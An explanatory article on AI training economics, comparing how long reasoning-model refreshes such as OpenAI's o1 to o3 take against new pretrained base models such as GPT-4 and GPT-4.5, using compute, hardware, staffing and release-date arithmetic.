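# Why reasoning models are replaced every few months and base models every year or more

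## How models are trained, and what counts as a new generation

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a very large collection of text to produce text. Developers build one in stages, and how often new models appear depends on which stages they repeat. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which popularised the term *reasoning model* for a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. About three months later the company announced a much stronger successor, o3. Almost three years had passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, earlier OpenAI models that were not trained to reason this way. OpenAI wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that the constraints on improving o1 by further training "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining".

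### From raw text to a reasoning model

Pretraining comes first and usually takes longest. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes "weeks or months" and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a *base model*, which has absorbed a great deal of general knowledge but follows instructions poorly.

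*Post-training* is all the training that comes afterwards. Developers fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. *Reasoning training* is a type of reinforcement learning in which the model writes out long solutions to problems and receives a reward when the final answer is correct.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the details of such a step in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began with a finished base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. At each step of one run the model received 32 problems and wrote 16 solutions to each. Suppose that one of the problems asks how many divisors the number 360 has (the answer is 24). A simple program reads the last line of each of the 16 solutions and awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation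 about 0.43. The algorithm then scores every solution against its own group:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Each right solution therefore scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights to make the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how much a single update can change the model. DeepSeek also rewarded solutions for following a set format, which the example leaves out. After 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

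For this to work, people have to find problems with checkable answers and the right difficulty, but they don't have to write out correct solutions. If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all 16 fail, no attempt scores better than the others and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Developers measure *training compute*, the amount of arithmetic that training requires, in FLOP (floating-point operations, single additions or multiplications). A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight per token of training text, so a model with 32 billion weights that trains on 5.5 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute used for reasoning training, relative to pretraining, varies widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, put it at about 20% of pretraining compute for DeepSeek-R1 and less than 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which had first learned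 from examples written by another reasoning model.

*Inference compute* is what a model uses to answer, and it grows with the length of the answer. In Epoch AI's benchmark runs, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with "extended thinking" switched on. Inference also takes up much of reasoning training, because the model has to write solutions before they can be scored. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured this for Olmo 3, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The solutions averaged over 10,000 tokens, and writing them took 87% of the energy used in the larger reasoning model's own post-training. The chips that updated the weights were idle about three quarters of the time while they waited for solutions.

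### The parts of a release cycle

A *refresh* is a release made by further post-training an existing base model. A *new base* is a release built on a newly pretrained model. Both go through a similar cycle, but a refresh can skip parts of it.

| Part of the cycle | For a new base | For a refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Research and small trial runs | Text sources, model design, post-training methods | Post-training methods, new problems and checks |
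| Hardware | Often a larger cluster of chips | Usually the existing cluster |
| Main run | Pretraining | Skipped |
| Post-training | From the beginning | Further rounds, on the same base |
| Testing | Capability and safety tests | The same tests |
| Preparation for serving | New set-up if size or design has changed | Largely carried over |

Few developers publish how long each stage of training takes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a model with 32 billion weights, trained on a cluster of 1,024 chips. It took 56 days to get from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. Pretraining took about 47 of those days, including two short final stages on selected text and long documents, and post-training took about 9. The team then continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days, on 224 chips, and released the result as Olmo 3.1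 Think, which is a refresh in its simplest form. These times will not apply to the largest companies, whose models and clusters are many times bigger, and they exclude the work the team did to settle on its method.

The work before that point is considerable, and a refresh does not escape it. Of all the chip-hours that went into training Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues attribute 82% to development: trial runs, failed runs and comparisons of methods. For pretraining the share was 68.5%, and for every post-training stage it was above 91%. Companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the runs behind released models took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. (These are shares of money. Trial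 runs tend to use chips less efficiently, so their share of the actual arithmetic is probably smaller.)

Skipping pretraining thus saves a smaller share of the total cost than one might expect. It probably saves a larger share of the time, because a developer can run many small trials in parallel, whereas a pretraining run must process its text in sequence.

Getting the hardware can take longer than the training run. Epoch AI estimated that a company can rent up to about $30 million worth of chips almost at once, waits around half a year for purchases of up to $1 billion, and needs one to two years to build a data centre costing about $3 billion. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year. Some projects go faster, and Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. The estimate also concerns a company's whole stock of chips, so a developer that already owns a large stock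 can give more of it to a single run without waiting.

The useful length of the main training run is also limited. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It calculated that runs longer than roughly nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who started later would have better chips and algorithms. Nine months is far less than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so most of a multi-year interval between new base models must come from other parts of the cycle or from a decision to release something else in the meantime.

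Developers test every model and prepare it for serving before release, which sets a minimum interval between releases, though they can shorten it by releasing an unfinished model. OpenAI ran safety tests on o1-preview before deploying it, but described it as an early version and said it was still working to make the model as easy to use as its existing ones.

A larger base model also makes refreshes slower, because it takes more time and compute to work through each practice problem. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), this is one likely reason OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5.

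### Between a refresh and a new base

*Continued pretraining* falls between the two. The developer trains an existing base model on more text, still using next-token prediction, and then repeats some or all of the post-training. This can add recent facts or improve the model in a weak subject without the cost of training a new model from scratch. Whether the result counts as a new base model depends on how much text the developer added, and there is no agreed threshold.

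Outsiders often cannot tell which of the three they are looking at. Epoch AI considers GPT-4o the likely base of o1. It also thinks it plausible that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, mostly because Anthropic described 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking off, as an upgraded version of 3.5 Sonnet. If so, the reasoning models probably needed less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors. Epoch AI is much less sure about o3, which may be based on GPT-4o or on the later GPT-4.1. If it was GPT-4.1, part of the improvement from o1 to o3 came from a different base, and comparing the two is a poor way to show what reasoning training can do in a few months.

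### Three meanings of "generation"

In ordinary use, a generation is a version number. For OpenAI's early models, the number indicated a technical change, since each whole step, such as GPT-2 to GPT-3, came with about 100 times more training compute. That stopped with GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was itself probably an attempt at a model to be named GPT-5. Companies choose these numbers, sometimes perhaps for commercial reasons. By November 2026 they had reached GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, according to reports listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Readers can't tell from either number how many times the developer had pretrained a new model.

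A stricter usage reserves "generation" for a new base model. This meaning is the most useful for explaining release intervals, but also the hardest to apply, for the reasons above.

Forecasters often define a new generation as a tenfold increase in compute. How much this raises total training compute depends on which part they count. OpenAI has presented o3 as a tenfold increase in compute over o1, and Epoch AI concludes that the figure almost certainly refers to reasoning training alone. If reasoning training uses 20% as much compute as pretraining, as estimated for DeepSeek-R1, multiplying it by ten raises the total from 1.2 to 3 times the pretraining compute, an increase of 2.5 times. If it starts at 1%, the total rises by only about 9%. A developer can take a step of that size in months, on chips it already has. A tenfold increase in pretraining requires far more compute because pretraining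 makes up most of the total.

o3 is a new generation if judged by its number or its reasoning compute. It may not be one if judged by its base model, and it almost certainly isn't if a new generation requires ten times the total compute. GPT-5 has a new whole number in its name but used less total compute than the model before it.

### Which dates to compare

The length of an interval also depends on which dates are used. The three months between o1-preview and o3 run from the release of o1-preview to the announcement of o3, which the public could not use until April 2025. The gap between the two releases is about seven months. Epoch AI gives four months because it counts from the finished version of o1, released in December 2024. GPT-4's interval is roughly ten times as long as the three-month gap, about eight times as long as the four-month gap, and about five times as long as the seven-month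 gap.

The best starting point for measuring how long a model takes to make would be the date work began, but that date is seldom public and is not easy to define. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, so work would have begun between eight and twenty months before o1-preview was released. Spending records help only a little. Denain and Wu compared each period of spending with the models released a quarter later, assuming that companies pay for compute several months before a release.

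Projects also overlap, so the interval between two releases can be shorter than the time it took to build the second model. A developer that needs a year for each model but starts a new one every three months will release one every three months once the first is ready. Release dates are still the most practical basis for comparing model lines, because companies publish them more consistently than other dates.

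## OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini

When OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, Jason Wei, a researcher there, wrote that progress from o1 to o3 had taken only three months, and that reinforcement learning on written reasoning would be "way faster than pretraining paradigm of new model every 1-2 years". His colleague Noam Brown pointed to the same three months and saw "every reason to believe this trajectory will continue". The blogger thezvi collected both posts and some early objections in *o3, Oh My*.

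Wei's post describes one past step and forecasts later ones. The past step was large. According to the programmer Simon Willison's notes on the livestream, o1-preview scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 83.3% and o3 scored 96.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o3 scored 87.7% and o1 about 78%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o3 solved about 25%, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. These were OpenAI's own figures, and the company described the model behind them as "an early version" in posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Sam Altman-Run OpenAI Unveils o3 and o3-mini Models for Public Safety Testing* (2024).

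### Counting the days

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*). It released o3 on 16 April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), skipping the name o2 because of a possible trademark conflict. These dates give three defensible intervals, which the table compares with Wei's figure of one to two years for a new pretrained model.

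| From | To | Days | How many such intervals fit into 1–2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview released | o3 announced | 99 | 3.7–7.4 |
| Full o1 released | o3 released | 132 | 2.8–5.5 |
| o1-preview released | o3 released | 216 | 1.7–3.4 |

The 99-day figure is a better comparison than it looks, despite its mismatched dates, because it is also the time from the first public results for o1 to the first for o3. OpenAI's September post already gave scores for the full o1, including the 83.3% on the AIME that OpenAI showed again in December. (That score came from taking the most common answer among 64 attempts. With a single attempt, o1 scored 74.4%.) The 132-day figure compares two finished products. The 216-day figure compares an unfinished product with a finished one, which makes the step look slower than it was, but it does show how long users of o1-preview waited for o3.

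Davidad, a researcher whom thezvi quotes, pointed out that OpenAI had finished safety testing o1-preview before announcing it, but announced o3 before testing began. thezvi adjusted for this and put the real gap at four to five months, close to the 132 days between the full releases of o1 and o3.

Another 117 days passed between the announcement of o3 and its release, more than half of the 216 days. OpenAI spent some of that time on testing. It accepted applications from outside safety researchers until 10 January, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini*, and an internal advisory group later reviewed its evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The model also changed. In the release post, OpenAI said it had rebuilt its safety training data and used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to use tools such as web search, though it did not say how much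 of this it did after December.

Cost was probably another reason for the wait. In one test in December, o3 used thousands of dollars' worth of computation on single puzzles. By April, OpenAI said, o3 outperformed o1 at the same cost and speed, and Willison noted that its price per token was slightly lower than o1's.

On the day it released o3, OpenAI also released o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper model that replaced o3-mini. It never released a full-size model called o4. The series therefore includes only one step between full-size models, from o1 to o3, although the numbering could suggest that OpenAI went from o1 to o4 in seven months. Everything that Wei and Brown inferred about the pace of reasoning models is based on that one step.

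### Why the step could be quick

OpenAI could build o3 without starting a new pretraining run after o1. It could have reused o1's base or pretrained a newer one while still working on o1, and there is some evidence for a newer one. Willison noticed that o3's training data ends on 31 May 2024, the same date as GPT-4.1's, which fits Epoch AI's suggestion that GPT-4.1 was the base. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), Nathan Lambert thought the simplest explanation for the short interval was that OpenAI had used the same design and training method on a larger scale, but he also suspected a larger base model because o3 seemed so expensive to run. OpenAI's low price in April is weak evidence against a much larger base, since companies can set prices as they like.

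The tenfold increase in training compute is better documented, and comes from a chart of AIME scores that OpenAI showed during the livestream. The presenters did not say which compute they meant. Epoch AI inferred that it was reasoning compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scores around 25%. A model with so little total training could hardly solve an AIME problem. If the chart showed total compute, OpenAI would also have had to train a series of models and stop each one's pretraining early, which makes little sense. In April OpenAI confirmed the increase, describing "an additional order of magnitude" of training compute in a passage about reinforcement learning.

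Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute the company multiplied by ten. Epoch AI's best evidence is DeepSeek-R1, which has similar benchmark scores to o1. R1's reasoning training took an estimated 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. o1 is probably a larger model, so its reasoning training may well have used more compute.

But if o1 needed the same amount, ten times as much would be 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that an H100, the standard AI chip at the time, performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real use, or 1.1 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would finish the job in about 23 days. If trial runs took up 91% of the chip-hours, the lowest share that Morrison and colleagues found for any post-training stage of Olmo 3, the whole project would need about eleven times as many chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips could still complete it in less than a month.

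For the same tenfold increase in pretraining, a developer would first need to build a bigger cluster. The largest training runs had by then passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and ten times that amount would occupy 100,000 H100s for almost 13 months, not counting trial runs. That is well past Epoch AI's nine-month limit.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, made the general form of this argument in January 2025. Every company was still spending little on reasoning training, wrote Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, so that "$1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains". He called this a "crossover point", at which a powerful method is new enough to be cheap. The reasoning becomes clearer with the approximate relationship that OpenAI's charts show between a model's score and its reasoning compute:

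score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Here *a* and *b* are constants for a given test. Each tenfold increase in compute adds *b* points, though the formula can't hold indefinitely because no score can exceed 100%. Going from $0.1 million to $1 million of compute costs an extra $0.9 million, while going from $100 million to $1 billion costs an extra $900 million for the same gain. A company can take the cheaper steps as soon as its researchers are ready, but it has to find enough chips for the expensive ones.

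Amodei had no access to OpenAI's accounts, and Epoch AI could not tell whether his dollar figures referred to any particular model. He was also arguing that DeepSeek's success did not weaken the case for restricting chip exports to China, an argument that would be stronger if DeepSeek-R1 had been cheap and easy to make. Still, the estimates for DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra support his main point. Nvidia's reasoning stage took 140,000 H100-hours, or about $280,000 at Epoch AI's rental price of $2 an hour.

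The pseudonymous writer Gwern suggested another reason for the speed in a comment quoted by Willison (2025), arguing that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor. If o1 takes three wrong turns on a hard problem before reaching the right answer, a program can confirm the answer, and the developer can then cut out the wrong turns to leave a clean worked solution. The next model learns from that solution instead of discovering it by trial and error, so the more problems o1 solves, the further ahead its successor starts.

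OpenAI may have done this for o3, but that is a guess. thezvi raised the same possibility and wrote that he did not know. Other developers do work this way. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on solutions from o3-mini. OpenAI has also documented a related method, in which one reasoning model is the starting point for another. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, it trained o1 further on programming, which raised the model's rating on the contest site Codeforces from 1,673 to 1,807.

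Smaller models also help because they are quick and cheap to run, which shortens the experiments that precede a full run. Hunter Lightman, one of the researchers behind o1, said in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that o1-mini let his team iterate faster.

### How much the first step was worth

A short interval means little if the new model is hardly better than the old one. For the step from GPT-4o to o1, Epoch AI tried to express the improvement in units of pretraining. It fitted a curve to the GPT models' scores on a benchmark, showing how scores rise with training compute. It then read off how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1, and divided:

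compute-equivalent gain = compute at which the curve reaches o1's score / GPT-4o's training compute

On GPQA Diamond the result was about 9, meaning that OpenAI would have had to train GPT-4o with roughly nine times as much compute to get o1's score without reasoning training. Reasoning training probably increased the compute by less than 20%. The training compute of the largest models was growing by a factor of about four a year, so a ninefold increase equals about 19 months of growth, which falls within Wei's one to two years.

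The number is very uncertain. Across several pairs of models and three benchmarks, Epoch AI's estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with 10 as a central value. Epoch AI had few data points, and some models may have seen the test questions during training. The curve also leaves out improvements in pretraining methods, which could make the estimate too low.

o1 also writes much longer answers than GPT-4o, so part of its advantage comes from inference compute. Users can turn off extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which let Epoch AI separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers. It found that the two contributed about equally. If the same were true of o1, each would account for a factor of about 3, and the training alone would equal nine or ten months of growth in pretraining compute.

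About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and OpenAI's testers did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o for some language tasks. More pretraining might have produced a broader improvement. The figure of 9 is best read as the value of reasoning training for problems with checkable answers.

The ninefold gain also came from introducing a new method, which a developer can do only once. The step from o1 to o3 instead scaled up a method that already worked, and there is no reason to assume that each such increase in scale will bring another ninefold gain.

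### The work before September 2024

One objection to the three-month figure is that OpenAI had something like o1 long before it told the public. In November 2023, the press reported that an OpenAI project named Q-Star could solve some mathematics problems, and reports about a project named Strawberry followed in 2024. Sequoia Capital's published interview confirms that Strawberry became o1. In it, Brown said that "a lot of years of research" had gone into the model and that much of it had led nowhere. Lightman had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make language models better at mathematics.

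OpenAI's own post proves that there was some delay. By 12 September the company had scores for the full o1, had trained the olympiad version on top of it, and had put o1-preview through safety tests. None of that happens in a day. The effect on the interval is simple to write down:

time between the two models inside OpenAI = 99 days + delay before announcing o1 − delay before announcing o3

If OpenAI announced o1 and o3 after equal delays, the interval between the two models was 99 days. thezvi's estimate of four to five months implies that the delay was one or two months longer for o1 than for o3. If the system behind the reports of November 2023 already counts as o1, and OpenAI announced o3 as soon as it had the results, then the delay for o1 was about ten months and the interval was about 13 months. In that case, Wei's contrast with pretraining would largely disappear.

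However, that last calculation treats the two models unequally, because it dates o1 from an early prototype and o3 from its first published results. OpenAI must have had prototypes of o3 as well, possibly before it released o1-preview. No public evidence shows that the 2023 system came close to o1's scores of September 2024. Wei's figure of one to two years for pretrained models also covers only the time between their public appearances and excludes earlier research. A fair comparison would treat earlier research the same way on both sides.

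The objection does limit what the three months can be used for. They measure how long OpenAI took to scale up a method once it worked. Finding the method took years, and those years are a better basis for predicting how soon the next new method will arrive.

### Whether the pace could last

Wei's claim about the step from o1 to o3 holds up reasonably well. OpenAI took well under a year by any of the three pairs of public dates, and a little over four months between the two full releases. His stronger claim, that a whole way of building models would keep moving at this speed, was based on that step alone.

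thezvi doubted in December 2024 that OpenAI could repeat the step so quickly. Much of the improvement, he argued, came from letting o3 spend over $1,000 on a single task, which a company cannot do many times over. The results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, suggest that he gave this too much weight. According to Interconnects, o3 scored 76% at the cheaper of two settings and 87% with about 172 times as much computation, while o1 had scored 32% at its high setting and around 50% in its most expensive version. Most of the gain was there before the extreme spending began. (OpenAI had, however, included some of the public practice puzzles in o3's training data, so the jump probably overstates the general improvement.)

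thezvi's other reason is harder to dismiss. A new method offers easy improvements at first, and researchers use those up. The cost argument points the same way. If o1's reasoning training cost $1 million and o3's $10 million, two more tenfold steps lead to $1 billion, and the next increase has to wait for new data centres just as pretraining does. Amodei expected the cheap phase to end quickly, and Epoch AI forecast that growth in reasoning compute would slow once it caught up with the largest training runs.

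Brown had been more cautious in the Sequoia Capital interview than in December. Asked what might hold back models that think for longer, he said that the idea behind GPT-2 was simple too, but OpenAI still needed years to get from there to GPT-4. He expected "a similar challenge" with reasoning.

The o-series ended before anyone could see who was right. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it announced that it would merge the series with its GPT models, so the next full-size model to use this kind of training was GPT-5. By then OpenAI could change the base model and the reasoning training in the same release, so the time between releases no longer measured the speed of reasoning training alone.

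## GPT-2 to GPT-4.5 and the time a larger base model takes

OpenAI released four main models from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5, each with far more pretraining than the last, at an average interval of two years. This is at the slow end of the one to two years that Jason Wei gave for a new pretrained model.

| Model | Released | Months since the previous model | Training compute (FLOP) | Where the compute figure comes from |
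|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | – | 1–4 × 10²¹ | Outside estimates |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 16 | 3 × 10²³ | Disclosed by OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Outside estimate, partly from leaked data |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 23 | 1–6 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate from chips and running time |

OpenAI stopped publishing compute figures after GPT-3 and declined to give GPT-4.5's size or compute, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025). Leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* indicated that GPT-4 was trained for 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. The range in the table is calculated by assuming those chips ran at 40% of their peak speed.

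In the interview *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Chen placed GPT-4.5 at the "next order of magnitude". Ten times GPT-4's compute is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which falls within Epoch AI's range. Chen also counted efficiency improvements toward this increase, so the compute may have grown less than tenfold.

The interval between GPT-2 and GPT-3 depends on which GPT-2 release date is used. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2 and held back the full model until November. GPT-3 followed seven months after the full release.

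### What filled GPT-4's 33 months

OpenAI says GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release, and that it spent six months making the model safer and more reliable. More than 50 outside specialists, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, tried to get harmful answers from the model, and OpenAI used their findings to train it further. The company also used lessons from ChatGPT, which it had launched in November 2022 with an older model.

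If the leaked figures are right, OpenAI spent about twice as long on GPT-4 after the main training run as on the run itself. Together, the two took only about ten months of the 33-month interval, the longest in the table. The other 23 months came before the run, and OpenAI spent them preparing for it. The company said at the launch that it had spent two years rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft, and that it had trained GPT-3.5 as a first test of the new system.

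### The GPT-4.5 project

OpenAI gave more detail about GPT-4.5 in April 2025, when it published a recorded conversation between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three of the people who built the model, Alex Paino, Amin Tootoonchian and Daniel Selsam. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes with quotations from the recording, the team began "basically two years ago or so", around the time of GPT-4's release, because it knew that a large new cluster of chips was coming.

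Preparation took the first year. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and OpenAI needed to find this out before the main run. The team therefore tested changes at several sizes and kept those that still helped as the model grew. It also did some very large trial runs to reduce the risk of the main one. Six to nine months before the main run began, the researchers and the engineers responsible for the hardware started designing the model and the training system together.

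The GPT-4.5 run needed more chips than OpenAI had in any one cluster, so the team spread it over several. This is difficult because the chips each process a share of the text at every step and have to combine their results before the weights change, and connections between clusters are slower than those within one. The software also has to keep the weights consistent across clusters. Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the team could not have trained GPT-4.5 on the system it had used for GPT-4.

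More chips also mean more breakdowns. If a chip, with its share of the cables and power supplies, fails once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, a cluster of 25,000 such chips has a failure every two hours, and one of 100,000 has a failure every half hour. Unless the system can work around the fault, the whole run stops and restarts from its last saved copy. GPT-4.5's hardware was also new, and failures were much more common early in the run, before the engineers understood it. Tootoonchian thought that another tenfold increase would require a system designed to tolerate faults, because the GPT-4.5 system was at the limit of what his team could keep running.

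Software also caused several faults with seemingly different symptoms, including a crash that came perhaps once in a hundred or a thousand steps. The engineers voted on the likely cause, and the right answer got the fewest votes. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the cause was a bug in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a widely used open-source library. Fixing that bug resolved all the faults. OpenAI writes most of its heavy operations itself and uses PyTorch for unusual cases, so the run relied on a part of the library that few other users ever reach.

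A developer that can repeat its reasoning training in a few weeks can soon try again after a disappointing result. Each attempt at GPT-4.5 would have tied up the chips for three months or more and cost around $200 million, a figure Epoch AI gave for illustration. The team therefore started with known problems unsolved, to avoid further delay, and made fixes during the run. It watched the measurements for anything unexpected, though about half of the alarming signs turned out to be harmless. Progress was so slow at first that the run was projected to take something like two more years, until a few fixes cut that to a feasible length.

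Reporters had heard that OpenAI stopped and restarted the run. Chen didn't deny it, but told Kantrowitz that the company does this with all its main models, including GPT-4 and the o-series.

The speakers gave round numbers, so this breakdown is rough. The release came about 22 months after the project started. Preparation took 12 of those months and the training run took three to five and a half, which leaves about five to seven for post-training, testing and any delays the speakers did not mention. That is close to the seven months OpenAI spent on GPT-4 after training.

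The same schedule may not apply to another model. Chen attributed the long gap after GPT-4 partly to OpenAI's focus on reasoning models, whereas according to the recording, GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. These accounts may both be true of different periods, but if Chen is right, a company working only on a larger base model could have finished one sooner. Much of the effort also comes from being the first to train a model at a given scale. According to Weights & Biases, OpenAI could by then retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people than it first needed.

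### How long the chips need

The hardware limit is a matter of arithmetic:

training time = training compute / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the leaked figures for GPT-4 match the estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if utilisation was a little over 30%.

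A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP per second at 40% utilisation. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, near the middle of the range for GPT-4.5, would take 7.5 million seconds, or 87 days. The table applies the same calculation to other sizes, and to a later cluster with four times as many chips, each two and a half times as fast.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | 100,000 H100s | 400,000 faster chips |
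|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 | 6 days | 14 hours |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 15 | 87 days | 9 days |
| 2 × 10²⁷ | 100 | 579 days | 58 days |

The bottom row shows the step that OpenAI's old numbering would have required for GPT-5. On 100,000 H100s it takes 19 months, more than twice Epoch AI's nine-month limit. In nine months the cluster can perform about 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 50 times GPT-4's compute. Better algorithms can make up some of the difference, but a developer had to wait for a bigger cluster to get the full hundredfold increase in compute.

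Bob McGrew, who used to lead research at OpenAI, described the same constraint in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He said that a pretraining run fills the data centre for months and that the next one has to wait for a new data centre, which "takes years". A step in reasoning, he said, was taking about six months.

Epoch AI's lead times are a little more optimistic. At about $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost around $3 billion, and Epoch AI's lead time for a cluster at that cost is one to two years. The cluster in the last column, which is ten times as fast, would take two to three years. It is roughly the size planned for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. In September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4's release, Epoch AI still expected that site to open in phases.

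xAI's 122 days for Colossus show that construction can go much faster, at least for a company that already has a building and can get the chips and the electricity. Nor does the construction time simply add to the rest. The GPT-4.5 team planned its run while the new cluster was still on the way, so what delays the start is the slower of the two.

By late 2024 a company with 100,000 H100s could repeat a run of GPT-4's size in under a week (top row of the table), so only a much larger base model had to wait for new hardware. Developers made use of this. Google said its mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro performed about as well as the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Anthropic said Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the larger Claude 3 Opus on several benchmarks (Lee 2024, *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*).

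McGrew saw this as the main use for pretraining in 2025. A developer that wants a design that costs less to run or handles longer documents has to pretrain a model from scratch and then repeat the reasoning training. The intervals of about two years apply to larger base models, so they are a poor guide to how often a developer can replace its base model with one of similar size.

### The supply of text

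A larger run also needs more text. Compute grows with both weights and tokens, and developers usually increase the two together, so a hundred times the compute means about ten times as many of each.

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the supply of training data was "still quite good", according to Lee. By the end of 2024 he had left OpenAI and changed his mind. Bell's *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It* recounts his argument at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, that there is only one internet and it isn't growing.

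Members of the GPT-4.5 team said that compute had been the main limit up to GPT-4, but that with GPT-4.5 the main limit was the supply of some kinds of data. OpenAI supplemented public text with material from partners and text written by smaller models. One estimate from the recording is that language models need around 100,000 times as much data as people do to learn the same thing. That leaves a lot of room for better methods, but the team expected gains of 10% or 20% at a time. To make up for a tenfold shortage of text, a developer would need about 13 successive gains of 20%, or 24 of 10%.

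Each gain takes research and trial runs, so a shortage of text mainly lengthens the preparation. Outsiders can't easily judge how severe the shortage was for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI has not said how much text it used or how much more it could have found.

### The price of serving a large model

A large base model still takes a lot of computation to run after training. A model performs about two FLOP for every weight it uses to produce one token, so a model that uses ten times as many weights needs about ten times as much computation to produce the same answer.

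OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. Fortune (2025) put this at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o, which implies GPT-4o prices of $2.50 for input and $10 for output. A 2,000-token question with a 500-token answer would cost 22.5 cents with GPT-4.5 and one cent with GPT-4o. If each model first reasoned for 10,000 tokens, that would add $1.50 with GPT-4.5 and 10 cents with GPT-4o. A very large base model is therefore an awkward starting point for a reasoning model, both for users and for the developer that has to train it.

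GPT-4.5's price may not reflect what it cost to run, since OpenAI may have set it high to limit demand. But the company was short of chips. Altman called GPT-4.5 a "giant, expensive model" and said the shortage had delayed its wider release, Sherwood News reported. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) says that OpenAI was already unsure whether to keep offering the model to developers, because it had to balance this against building future models. Less than seven weeks later, it decided not to. *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives* describes how the company released the smaller GPT-4.1 and scheduled GPT-4.5, its largest model, for removal.

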